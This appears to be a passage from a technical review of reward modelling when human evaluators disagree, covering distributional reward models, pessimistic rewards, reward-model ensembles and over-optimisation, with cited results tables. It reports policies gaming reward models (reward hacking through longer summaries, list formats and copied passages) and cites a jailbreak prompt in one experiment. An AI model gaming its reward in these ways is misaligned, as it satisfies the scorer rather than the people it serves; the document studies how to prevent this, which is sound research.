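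The researchers detect divided pairs by computing |μ_A − μ_B| − λ(σ_A + σ_B), which compares the gap in means with the spread. They chose λ on separate data. A low value suggests a divided pair. For a single-score model, they use only the size of the reward gap. The detection figures below give the chance that a method ranks a random divided pair as more likely to be divided than a random other pair, so guessing would score 0.5. Accuracy is how often a model picks the response that an individual evaluator preferred.

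| Reward model | MultiPref accuracy | MultiPref detection | HelpSteer2 accuracy | HelpSteer2 detection |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bradley–Terry, majority labels | 66.3% | 0.458 | 68.3% | 0.482 |
| Bradley–Terry, all labels | 64.8% | 0.438 | 67.8% | 0.489 |
| Mean and variance, earlier training method | 53.3% | 0.549 | 57.4% | 0.573 |
| Mean and variance, new training method | 66.4% | 0.615 | 68.4% | 0.582 |
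| Five-way rating classifier | – | – | 65.9% | 0.648 |

The new model was as accurate as the standard ones and much better at finding pairs that divided evaluators. The earlier training method, devised by Siththaranjan and colleagues, also predicts a mean and a variance, but it ignores ties and does not distinguish slight from significant preferences. Much of the improvement over it therefore probably comes from the extra detail in the labels. The experiment doesn't show how much a Bradley–Terry model would have gained from the same detail.

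A detection score of 0.615 is still only modestly above chance. It is uncertain by roughly 0.07 in either direction because the MultiPref test set has only 74 strongly divided pairs. If the model's scores followed normal distributions, flagging the most suspect fifth of pairs would catch about 31% of the strongly divided ones, and over three quarters of the flags would be false alarms.

Predicted variance can also be used to lower the reward of disputed responses, but the researchers used it for evaluation. They applied the rating classifier, which predicts how many people would give each score from 1 to 5, to WildBench, a benchmark of real users' prompts on which a language model grades the responses. On 21 of the 50 prompts it ranked most divisive, some models complied and others refused, and the grader always favoured compliance. In six cases, one model asked the user to clarify an unclear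 prompt, and it lost in five of them. A model whose developer deliberately chose a cautious policy would score badly on such prompts.

A normal distribution has one peak, so it may not fit real disagreement. *Diffusion Reward Models* (2026) reports that individual judgements in these two datasets often form clusters or opposite camps, with few people near the mean. *Pairwise Calibrated Rewards for Pluralistic Alignment* (2025) avoids the problem by training a set of reward models that each score one response above the other. The aim is for the proportion of models favouring a response to match the proportion of people who favour it.

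### Synthetic judgements where only one label exists

All of these methods need several judgements per pair, and most datasets have one. Padmakumar, Jin and colleagues (2024), in *Beyond the Binary*, fill the gap with a language model. They sampled ten judgements of every training pair from Llama-3-70B and turned the vote into a margin:

m = |votes for A − 5| / 5.

A 5–5 vote gives a margin of 0, 7–3 gives 0.4 and 10–0 gives 1. The loss for each pair becomes −ln σ(r(chosen) − r(rejected) − m), where "chosen" still refers to the original human label. At a reward gap of 1, the gradient widening the gap has a magnitude of 0.27 if the synthetic vote was even and 0.50 if it was unanimous. Contested pairs therefore end up with relatively small gaps. But they keep the ordinary single-label loss, so nothing stops an isolated gap from growing.

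The margin also doesn't depend on which side won the synthetic vote. If the human evaluator chose B and all ten synthetic judgements favour A, the margin is 1, and training pushes harder towards B. A soft label that combined the eleven judgements would push towards A.

For the test, three people estimated how many out of ten people would prefer each response in 150 pairs. The table shows how strongly the reward models' predictions correlated with the average of their estimates.

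| Test pairs | Number | Standard model | Model with margins |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt has several good answers | 106 | 0.57 | 0.63 |
| Prompt has one correct answer | 44 | 0.80 | 0.80 |
| Several good answers, unfamiliar datasets | 34 | 0.25 | 0.38 |
| Responses are paraphrases of each other | 26 | 0.63 | 0.65 |

The standard model did worst on prompts with several good answers, and margins helped most there, as we would expect if they carry information about taste. But a correlation from 34 pairs is uncertain by about 0.3 in either direction. The comparison is also slightly uneven, because the researchers tuned the new model's learning rate but downloaded the standard model ready-made. Padmakumar and colleagues acknowledge that evidence is mixed on whether language models can stand in for a varied population.

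Sampling a language model repeatedly may not be the best way to predict how much people will disagree. Ni and colleagues compared two methods. One asked the model directly what share of people would give an answer, and the other asked it ten times for the most likely answer and counted the responses. Asking directly predicted the variance of human labels better in 95% of 120 matched comparisons, but counting was usually better at finding the majority's answer.

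### The case for treating disagreement as noise

Many developers assume that dissent is mostly error, and their results are often good. *HelpSteer2-Preference* (Wang, Bukharin and colleagues, 2025) describes how NVIDIA prepared new comparisons of the HelpSteer2 responses, on a scale from −3 to 3. The filtering, much like that for HelpSteer3-Preference, removed 10% of pairs because the judgements were too far apart and another 22% because they averaged out near zero. A pair with judgements of −1, −1 and 1 was removed, although two of the three people had agreed. Weighted kappa rose from 0.49 to 0.88. Filtering left 7,118 pairs, some of which were held back for validation. A reward model trained on the rest led RewardBench in October 2024 with 94.1%.

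The paper shares three authors with *Diverging Preferences*, and the two do not strictly conflict. RewardBench gives each comparison one correct answer, so ignoring divided opinion does not lower a model's score there.

A less drastic approach keeps every judgement but trusts some evaluators more than others. *Reliability-Aware LLM Alignment from Inconsistent Human Feedback* (2026) estimates a reliability for each MultiPref evaluator and finds an average of 0.646. The lowest scores mostly belong to people who had labelled very few pairs. The reliability weights in *RE-PO* improved on ordinary DPO, and the paper reports that the gains held up when a different language model judged the responses. These methods can remove real errors, but because they infer reliability from the labels, with no independent record of the right answer, they may also rate a careful evaluator with an unusual taste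 as unreliable.

Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, raise the more fundamental objection that some labels express no preference at all. In PRISM, a dataset of conversations that people rated from 1 to 100, one person rated the same exchange of greetings 10, 50 and 100 on different occasions. The researchers examined 44 cases in which someone gave identical responses ratings at least 15 points apart. They judged that the person had no real preference in 25 cases and had formed one on the spot in 14. For instance, someone who rated a neutral answer about whether Kanye West is a good role model at both 87 and 54 may have found it balanced on one occasion and evasive on the other. Only one case looked like a genuine opinion that had not settled.

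Those 44 cases were the inconsistent ones, so the proportions don't describe ordinary labels. In PRISM, people's two ratings differed by less than 15 points in about 80% of 683 pairs of very similar items. Ghafouri and colleagues also accept that many comparisons between two concrete responses reflect stable preferences.

In PluriHarms, a dataset in which 100 people rated how harmful prompts were, the less consistent half gave ratings 13 points lower on average, on a 100-point scale. Removing the most inconsistent people changed the majority verdict on 18.6% of prompts. Averaging over enough people would cancel symmetric noise, but here the inconsistent raters pulled the mean towards leniency. Part of the pattern may be an artefact, since someone who rates almost everything near 100 has little room to be inconsistent. It is not known whether removing the inconsistent raters would produce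 a better reward model.

### Telling error from taste

Kraus and Kroll (2025), in *Maximizing Signal in Human-Model Preference Alignment*, suggest starting with the task when interpreting disagreement. Counting how often the name Susan appears in a document has one right answer, so disagreement means someone made a mistake. Saying what an image shows is usually straightforward but leaves room for real ambiguity. Deciding whether a remark is sexist depends on people's experiences and beliefs, so developers should expect disagreement and keep it. Choosing between two chatbot answers often involves both fact and taste, because one answer may contain a factual mistake and also be shorter.

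Even on subjective tasks, some disagreement is error. Kraus and Kroll recommend removing as much of it as possible in advance with practice rounds, short sessions, attention checks and a pilot study to see why people differ. They warn against writing ever stricter rules to force agreement. UCLA researchers studying television violence reached high agreement with detailed definitions, but their scheme put *America's Funniest Home Videos* in the same category as the crime series *Walker, Texas Ranger*.

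In their own case study, people disagreed widely despite these precautions. They trained 86 people, asked them whether questions from PRISM called for a subjective or value-based answer, and excluded six who failed an attention check. Agreement among the remaining 80 was only 0.21, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. This is consistent with the task being subjective, but it doesn't prove that every remaining difference was one of opinion.

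Repeated questions test the labels more directly. Ghafouri and colleagues propose showing evaluators some items twice, rewording others and swapping the order of responses. People with a settled preference should answer consistently. These checks can't detect when evaluators consistently interpret the question differently from one another, such as when one takes "helpful" to mean informative and another takes it to mean comforting.

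Strength of preference is an easier clue to obtain. *Uncertainty-Normalized Margins for Direct Preference Optimization* (2026) hid one evaluator's judgement on pairs in HelpSteer3 and examined those where the others all preferred the same response. The hidden judgement was more likely to match theirs when their preferences were strong. The test cannot show whether strong judgements reflect a larger difference in quality or merely less noise.

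The most thorough method is to ask people for their reasons. In *VariErr NLI* (2024), four annotators decided whether one sentence followed from another, contradicted it or did neither, and explained each label. At least a month later, they judged whether their own and one another's explanations made sense. For one item about Jesuits in Asia, only one annotator answered that the second sentence followed from the first. That annotator no longer accepted the explanation on review, so the researchers recorded an error. The researchers counted a minority label as legitimate variation if its explanation held up. The two rounds took each annotator about 41 hours for 500 items, or around 20 minutes per item for all four combined. That is too slow for tens of thousands of preference pairs, but a developer could use the method on a sample to estimate how much of the disagreement in a dataset is error.

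## Lowering the reward where judgements or models disagree

Suppose every evaluator gives one response a 3 out of 5, while half give another response a 1 and half give it a 5. Both responses average 3, so training on the mean treats them as equally good. A developer who also keeps the spread of the ratings can lower the reward for the disputed response, a practice researchers call pessimism. Whether this makes sense depends on why the ratings differ.

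### Spread between people and spread between models

The disputed response's scores have a standard deviation of 2 because people want different things. Asking a thousand more people would measure that spread more precisely but would not shrink it.

Reward models can also disagree with one another. Five models trained on the same data with different random seeds will score a response differently when the data don't determine how good it is. New judgements of similar responses reduce this disagreement. *RewardUQ* (2026), an ETH Zurich comparison of methods, uses the standard terms "epistemic uncertainty" for uncertainty that comes from limited data and "aleatoric uncertainty" for variation in the judgements themselves.

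Either spread can occur without the other. With enough data on the disputed response, all five reward models would score it close to 3, even though the evaluators still disagreed. For an unfamiliar response, the models' scores might range from 1 to 5 when every person would rate it 2. An ensemble (several reward models whose scores are combined) is therefore a poor detector of divisive responses. In content moderation, *Two Uncertainties Are Not One* (2026) likewise found that a model's confidence in a single answer did not reflect human disagreement, while the spread of its answers to several sub-questions reflected some of it.

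Banerjee, Saha and Gopalan (2024), in *Risk-Aware Alignment Must Incorporate Reward Uncertainty*, trained ten reward models with the same data and settings to measure how far they disagree. They then used them to score the pairs in RewardBench on a scale from 1 to 20. The table shows the median variance across the ten models.

| Type of prompt | Variance of the better response's score | Variance of the gap between the two scores |
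|---|---|---|
| Chat | 3.81 | 1.38 |
| Hard chat | 4.53 | 0.24 |
| Safety | 5.14 | 0.85 |
| Reasoning | 4.44 | 0.01 |

A variance of 4 means that a typical score is about two points from the models' average. Much of this variation is harmless, because adding two points to both responses' scores doesn't change the preference between them. The gap between the two responses' scores varies less across models, and on reasoning prompts it hardly varies at all.

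Some disagreement remains, and ignoring it can lead to poor choices. Banerjee and colleagues simulated a choice among three options in which the worst option had the least reliable score. A policy that relied on the scores alone had a 39% chance of doing worse than picking at random. A policy that also took the scores' variances into account had a 0.15% chance.

They also prove which small change to a policy is least likely to make it worse, assuming normally distributed errors. If the errors are independent, the rule divides each response's lead over a baseline by the variance of its error, so a lead of 2 with a variance of 4 counts as much as a lead of 0.5 with a variance of 1.

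### A pessimistic reward

Most methods subtract a penalty instead. Hahami, Zimmermann and colleagues (2026), in *A Unifying Lens on Reward Uncertainty in RLHF*, derive one from the idea of an opponent who tries to make each response look bad. They replace the response's single score with a probability distribution p over possible rewards. The opponent may swap p for any other distribution Q, but pays β times the KL divergence between them. The pessimistic reward is the lowest total that the opponent can reach:

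min over Q of { E_Q[r] + β·KL(Q‖p) }.

The solution uses the same rearrangement as the best policy under a KL penalty. Let C be the average of exp(−r/β) under p, and define

Q*(r) = p(r)·exp(−r/β) / C.

The total then equals β·KL(Q‖Q*) − β·ln C. The divergence is zero when the opponent chooses Q*, which leaves

pessimistic reward = −β·ln E[exp(−r/β)].

When β is very large, the penalty stops the opponent from changing anything, and the result is the mean. As β approaches zero, the penalty vanishes, and the result approaches the lowest possible reward. If p is a normal distribution with mean μ and variance σ², the formula is exactly μ − σ²/(2β). For other distributions, that expression gives only the first terms of a series, and the next term depends on how lopsided the distribution is.

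The response that everyone rates 3 has a reward of 3 at every β. The table shows how the reward changes with β for the response that half the evaluators rate 1 and half rate 5.

| β | Pessimistic reward | Gaussian form, μ − σ²/(2β) |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 2.8 | 2.8 |
| 4 | 2.5 | 2.5 |
| 1 | 1.7 | 1.0 |
| 0.5 | 1.3 | −1.0 |
| 0.1 | 1.1 | −17.0 |

The opponent raises the weight on the rating of 1 from 50% to 73% at β = 4, and to 98% at β = 1. The Gaussian form is accurate while the penalty is small. At β = 1 it equals 1, the lowest rating that anyone gave. At smaller β it is meaningless because it falls below 1, and no mixture of ratings between 1 and 5 can average less than 1.

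Hahami and colleagues still recommend the Gaussian form for small ensembles, because at a low β a single unusually low score dominates the exact formula. The spread is hard to estimate in any case, since with five reward models the variance estimate is typically off by about 71%.

They use the same β for the opponent and for the KL penalty on the policy, although they note that the two could differ. At the values of 0.1 and 0.05 discussed earlier, the variance would then be multiplied by 5 or 10 respectively.

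Uncertainty alone does not require pessimism. Hahami and colleagues also derive a Bayesian version without an opponent, β·ln E[exp(r/β)], which raises the reward of uncertain responses. At β = 1 it would give the disputed response a reward of 4.3. The argument for the pessimistic version is that optimisation selects for responses whose scores are too high, so overestimates are more dangerous than underestimates.

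In their paper, p represents uncertainty about the reward, and the penalty is useful only if the estimated spread reflects real uncertainty. They warn that standard training labels make this estimate less well calibrated because they record a 51% preference and a 99% preference identically. Mean judgements from several evaluators would preserve the difference. The formula is mathematically easy to apply to people's ratings, as in the table, but that use needs a separate justification. The paper is a derivation and reports no training runs.

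### Ensembles of reward models

The main experiments with pessimism date from 2023, and they penalised disagreement between reward models. Coste and colleagues compared three ways of combining the scores of five models:

- the mean of the scores
- the lowest score
- the mean minus λ times the variance

Suppose four models score a response 1 and the fifth wrongly scores it 6, while all five score a rival response 1.8. The first response has a mean of 2, so the mean rule picks it. Its lowest score is 1, so the worst-case rule picks the rival. Its variance is 4, so with λ = 0.1 the variance rule lowers its score to 1.6 and also picks the rival.

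The mean and the lowest score are the two limits of Hahami and colleagues' formula, and the variance rule is its Gaussian form with λ = 1/(2β).

Coste and colleagues used a policy with 1.4 billion parameters and proxy reward models with 7 million, 44 million or 1.3 billion. Each ensemble's members were trained on the same data and differed only in their random seeds. A gold model with 7 billion parameters supplied the labels, and in half of the experiments the researchers flipped 25% of them. The members' disagreement therefore reflected missing knowledge and label noise, not differences in taste.

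In best-of-n sampling with the 44-million-parameter models, ensembles improved the final gold score over a single reward model by about 30% with clean labels and 75% with noisy ones. The worst-case and variance rules showed no over-optimisation in either condition, but the mean rule over-optimised when the labels were noisy.

Over-optimisation was harder to prevent with PPO. Without a KL penalty, the two pessimistic rules reduced it but did not eliminate it. Adding a small penalty of 0.01 prevented it without noticeably lowering the final score. With a single reward model, preventing it required a penalty of 0.2, which lowered the final score considerably.

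The members' disagreement during PPO shows why the mean rule was weaker. With noisy labels, the variance between members started higher, and it grew to about 2.5 times its initial value under the mean rule but only about 1.2 times under the variance rule. Training on the mean score had evidently moved the policy towards responses that some members overrated. The higher starting variance suggests that less noisy labels, such as averages over several evaluators, would reduce disagreement between ensemble members.

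The results were not very sensitive to the settings. Four members did nearly as well as five, and most reasonable values of λ worked. But the values that worked don't match the theory. One PPO experiment used a λ of 0.1, whereas the formula of Hahami and colleagues gives 50 for a KL penalty of 0.01. They suggest that a freely chosen λ may compensate for badly calibrated variances.

### Errors that every member makes

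Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues were less optimistic in *Helping or Herding?* (2023). At Google, they trained reward models on human preferences between responses in helpful conversations and between summaries of Reddit posts. A third task rewarded summaries for agreeing with their source. They pretrained five language models at each of three sizes, from 220 million to 3 billion parameters, and fine-tuned each model five times per task, which gave 25 reward models per task and size.

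The 25 models were almost equally accurate on familiar data, but their judgements differed under optimisation. When two models with different pretraining each picked the best of 16 responses, they disagreed more than half the time on both preference tasks. Models that shared their pretraining agreed more but also tended to overrate the same responses.

This matters because the models in each of Coste and colleagues' ensembles shared their pretraining. The table compares the approaches on Reddit summaries, using best-of-n sampling, the mean score and the largest proxies. It shows how often a larger reward model scored the selected summary above one from the starting policy.

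| Reward used for selection | Win rate |
|---|---|
| One reward model, on average | 85.3% |
| Five models with the same pretraining | 87.3% |
| Five models with different pretraining | 90.0% |

Unlike Coste and colleagues, the Google researchers found little benefit in pessimism itself. The mean usually performed as well as or close to the best rule, and using the lowest score did worse overall. More cautious rules did slightly better only with smaller reward models on Reddit summaries. Hahami and colleagues point out that using the lowest score discards everything else the ensemble has learned, which is harmful when the members are few or very similar.

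Scores also need a common zero before they can be combined. Suppose one reward model scores every response to a prompt ten points lower than the others do. Its score is then always the lowest, so the worst-case rule uses only that model. Eisenstein and colleagues prevented this by adding a small penalty during training that pulls the sum of the scores for each pair of responses towards zero.

Reinforcement learning still led to over-optimisation, most often with single reward models and least often with ensembles of differently pretrained ones. Training also changed how the policies wrote. In helpful conversations, they used one list format in roughly 50% of answers, compared with about 8% in the preference data. Their Reddit summaries doubled in length and copied longer passages from the original post. When the reward was for factual consistency, summaries became shorter and left out numbers.

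The ensembles did not prevent any of this because all their members rewarded the same features. Preferred summaries in the training data were slightly longer than rejected ones, and every member extended that pattern to lengths outside the range of that data. Eisenstein and colleagues explain that ensembles estimate uncertainty well where a decision is close but underestimate it far from the training data, where optimisation takes the policy.

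Afrin and Shihab (2026), in *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking*, prove that the scores alone can't reveal an error that all the models share. If every model adds a point for length, the scores are the same as they would be if longer answers really were a point better. Developers need an outside check, such as a test with known answers. *Theoretical Limits of Language Model Alignment* (2026) shows that the shortfall in true reward shrinks in proportion to 1/√n with n reward models, but this result assumes that the models are unbiased.

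More recent methods try to make the members' errors less alike or to avoid using an ensemble. *Provably avoiding over-optimization in Direct Preference Optimization without knowing the data distribution* trains several DPO policies on separate parts of the data. Apart from a correction for each prompt, it combines them by giving each response the lowest probability that any policy assigns to it, then rescaling the results. If one policy gives a response a probability of 60% and another gives it 10%, the method uses 10% before rescaling. To sample from the combined policy, it draws a response from one member and accepts or rejects it according to the others, so prompts on which the members disagree take longer to answer. The method improved on DPO for models with 7 to 34 billion parameters, but its members still share a starting model.

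*From Curiosity to Caution* (2026) penalises unfamiliar responses. It adapts a technique in which one network learns to predict another's outputs on familiar examples, so that large prediction errors indicate an unfamiliar response. This targets the weakness that Eisenstein and colleagues identified, since a response can be unfamiliar even when every reward model scores it highly. The paper's proofs concern a deliberately simplified setting.

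### Learning a distribution of scores

Disagreement between people needs a different method from an ensemble. Siththaranjan and colleagues train one reward model to predict a distribution of scores for each response, which they call distributional preference learning. They stress that the spread of these scores represents hidden context and would remain even with infinite data.

One version predicts a mean μ and a standard deviation σ. If the scores of two responses are independent and normally distributed, the probability that an evaluator prefers a to b is

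Φ( (μ_a − μ_b) / √(σ_a² + σ_b²) ),

where Φ(z) is the probability that a standard normal variable falls below z. Training makes the observed choices as probable as possible. The other version, which the authors call categorical, assigns probabilities to a fixed set of evenly spaced scores. It can therefore represent two opposing camps, which a normal distribution can't.

They tested both versions on their mixture of helpfulness and harmlessness labels, where a helpful but dangerous answer should have received a wide distribution. They then computed the share of variation in scores that the responses explained. For the mean-and-variance version, it was 0.89 on helpfulness labels alone, 0.77 on harmlessness labels alone and 0.53 on the mixture. For the categorical version, it was 0.63, 0.53 and 0.41. Both versions detected the conflict, since the share was lowest on the mixture, but the values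 depend on the form of the model.

The researchers then ranked responses by the 1st percentile of their predicted scores, the value below which only 1% of the distribution lies. For a normal distribution, this is the mean minus 2.33 standard deviations. One jailbreak prompt asked for an encyclopedia article about tools for cutting down a stop sign. The mean-and-variance model gave the harmful article a higher mean than a refusal but also a wider spread, so the refusal had the higher 1st percentile.

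The table shows results for reward models trained on the mixed labels. Helpfulness accuracy is how often a model agrees with human helpfulness labels on harmless prompts.

| Reward model | Prefers the harmful response | Helpfulness accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Single score | 25.1% | 68.2% |
| Mean and variance, ranked by mean | 30.5% | 68.4% |
| Mean and variance, ranked by 1st percentile | 20.3% | 66.4% |
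| Categorical, ranked by mean | 32.1% | 66.2% |
| Categorical, ranked by 1st percentile | 13.4% | 66.2% |

Predicting a distribution helped only when combined with a penalty on its spread. When they ranked responses by the mean alone, both new models chose the harmful response more often than the ordinary model did. The penalty lowered accuracy on helpfulness by about two percentage points compared with the single score. The model trained only on harmlessness labels resisted jailbreaks even better, but it judged helpfulness no better than chance.

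The researchers deliberately mixed two criteria for the test, and most disagreements between people don't divide so cleanly. They measured only which response the reward models scored higher, and did not train a policy.

### Why pairwise choices do not settle the variance

A penalty on variance requires a good estimate of the variance, and choices between pairs provide little information about it. In *Variance-aware Reward Modeling with Anchor Guidance*, Fang, Han and colleagues (2026) prove that adding a constant to all the means in a mean-and-variance model, or multiplying all the means and standard deviations by the same positive number, leaves every predicted preference the same.

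If 80% of people prefer a to b, the formula above requires the gap in means to be 0.84 times the combined standard deviation. A gap of 0.84 with a standard deviation of 1 satisfies this, and so does a gap of 8.4 with a standard deviation of 10.

This ambiguity does not affect every use of the spread. If every mean and standard deviation doubles, the 1st percentile μ − 2.33σ doubles too, so the ranking of responses does not change. In the variance-penalised score μ − σ²/(2β), however, the mean doubles while the penalty quadruples, so two reward models that fit the data equally well can favour different responses.

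The 80% preference also doesn't show whether a or b is the divisive response, because only the sum of their variances enters the formula. If the vote splits evenly, the gap in means is zero and any variances fit the data, so the model can learn the size of the disagreement only from other comparisons that involve the same response or similar ones. Zhang and colleagues partly avoided this problem in *Diverging Preferences* by also training their mean-and-variance model on ties and on the strength of preferences.

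Fang and colleagues propose adding two simple labels for individual responses, which they call anchors. One records whether the response is better than a low threshold τ₁, and the other whether it is better than a high threshold τ₂. If shares q₁ and q₂ of people say yes, let z₁ and z₂ be the points at which Φ equals those shares. Then

σ = (τ₂ − τ₁)/(z₁ − z₂) and μ = τ₁ + σ·z₁.

Let the thresholds be −1 and 1. If 84% of people place a response above the low threshold and 16% place it above the high one, then z₁ is about 1 and z₂ about −1, so μ = 0 and σ = 1. If the shares for a second response are 69% and 31%, μ is still 0 but σ is 2. In a direct vote between the two responses, people would split evenly, and we couldn't work out μ or σ for either one from the result.

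Existing datasets rarely contain such labels, so Fang and colleagues generated them with the external reward model Skywork or with DeepSeek language models. Fang and colleagues then trained reward models on the share of evaluators who preferred each response. The table shows accuracy on RewardBench for reward models with 3 billion parameters.

| Reward model | Trained on MultiPref | Trained on HelpSteer3 |
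|---|---|---|
| Bradley–Terry, mean labels | 71.7% | 79.4% |
| Bradley–Terry, majority labels | 75.9% | 77.7% |
| Mean and variance, no anchors | 73.2% | 78.7% |
| With anchors from Skywork | 82.1% | 82.7% |
| With anchors from DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 80.4% | 83.8% |

Without anchors, predicting a variance brought no consistent benefit. The anchors helped considerably, but they also added knowledge from strong outside models that the other methods did not receive, so the experiment doesn't show how much of the gain came from determining the variance. On another benchmark, PPE-P, the MultiPref model with DeepSeek anchors scored 58.2%, slightly below the 59.3% of the plain model trained on mean labels. Each anchor label came from one automatic score, not from a vote, so the learned variance may differ from the spread of human opinion.

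Fang and colleagues then optimised a 1-billion-parameter policy against the reward models trained on MultiPref and scored the results with a 13-billion-parameter gold model. In best-of-n sampling, ranking by a lower percentile of the predicted reward gave higher gold scores. Under PPO, the models with anchors remained stable throughout training.

The comparison between the two Bradley–Terry models matters even more for averaging over evaluators. They performed similarly in best-of-n sampling, but under PPO the gold score soon fell with majority labels and not with mean labels. Both models were trained on the same votes, so this is fairly direct evidence that keeping the mean can delay over-optimisation. Part of the effect may come from scale, because majority labels produce larger reward gaps, which weaken the effect of a given KL penalty. Mean labels did not always prevent a rapid decline,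 since the mean-and-variance model without anchors was also trained on them and its score fell quickly.

### Who loses when disagreement lowers the reward

Penalising disagreement between reward models doesn't override anyone's opinion, and new labels can later resolve the disagreement. Penalising disagreement between people is harder to defend, because it can favour bland responses. A poem that half of readers love and half dislike scores lower than one that everybody finds acceptable, even though neither group of readers is mistaken.

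A strong penalty can also give a small minority a veto. If a share s of evaluators gives a response the lowest rating m, its pessimistic reward can't exceed

m + β·ln(1/s).

Suppose 99 people rate a response 5 and one rates it 1. The mean is 4.96, but the pessimistic reward is 4.6 at β = 1 and only 1.5 at β = 0.1. When β is small, one careless or hostile evaluator could sharply lower the reward for a response that everyone else considers excellent.

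The penalty also doesn't reliably protect minorities. In the earlier example with five evaluators, four preferred A by 1 unit each and the fifth preferred B by 10, so mean utility favours B. If the developer measures rewards relative to A, B is worth −1 to four people and 10 to the fifth. At β = 1, B's pessimistic reward is −0.8, so A wins with 0. If the developer measures relative to B instead, A is worth 1 to four people and −10 to the fifth. A's pessimistic reward is then −8.4, so B wins with 0. The evaluators' preferences are the same in both calculations, but the penalty favours the baseline response in each case.

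The Pell Grant example has the same structure. If the default is to leave out the grant information, pessimism can keep it out because most students mildly dislike seeing it, even though a few need it badly. Ratings on a fixed scale avoid this reversal because they have a common zero, but they also limit how strongly those few students can express their need.

The best reply to these objections concerns safety. Suppose four evaluators rate some medical advice 5, while a fifth, a pharmacist, rates it 1 because it overlooks a dangerous drug interaction. The mean is 4.2, which favours this advice over a cautious answer that everyone rates 3. At β = 1 the pessimistic reward of the risky answer falls below 3, so the cautious answer scores higher. If the pharmacist is right, choosing the risky answer could do far more harm than choosing the cautious one. The jailbreak results of Siththaranjan and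 colleagues support this use, because disagreement there marked answers that were helpful by one standard and dangerous by another.

A poem that four of five readers love could get the same numbers, and caution there would only make the writing duller. The penalty should therefore depend on how much harm a bad response could do. Developers can vary the penalty because the opponent's β in the formula can differ from the β that keeps the policy close to its starting model.

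Developers can also penalise disagreement between models and disagreement between people separately. Singha (2026), in *Uncertainty-Aware Reward Discounting for Mitigating Reward Hacking*, lowered rewards where an ensemble disagreed and where three simulated annotators disagreed. This reduced reward hacking by up to 93.6% in grid worlds and simulated control tasks. The method assumes that rewards are most wrong where disagreement is greatest, which fails for errors that everyone shares. Singha did not test it on language models. For a chatbot, separate penalties would let a developer lower the reward for disagreement between reward models on every prompt, but for disagreement between people mainly on prompts where a wrong answer could cause serious harm.
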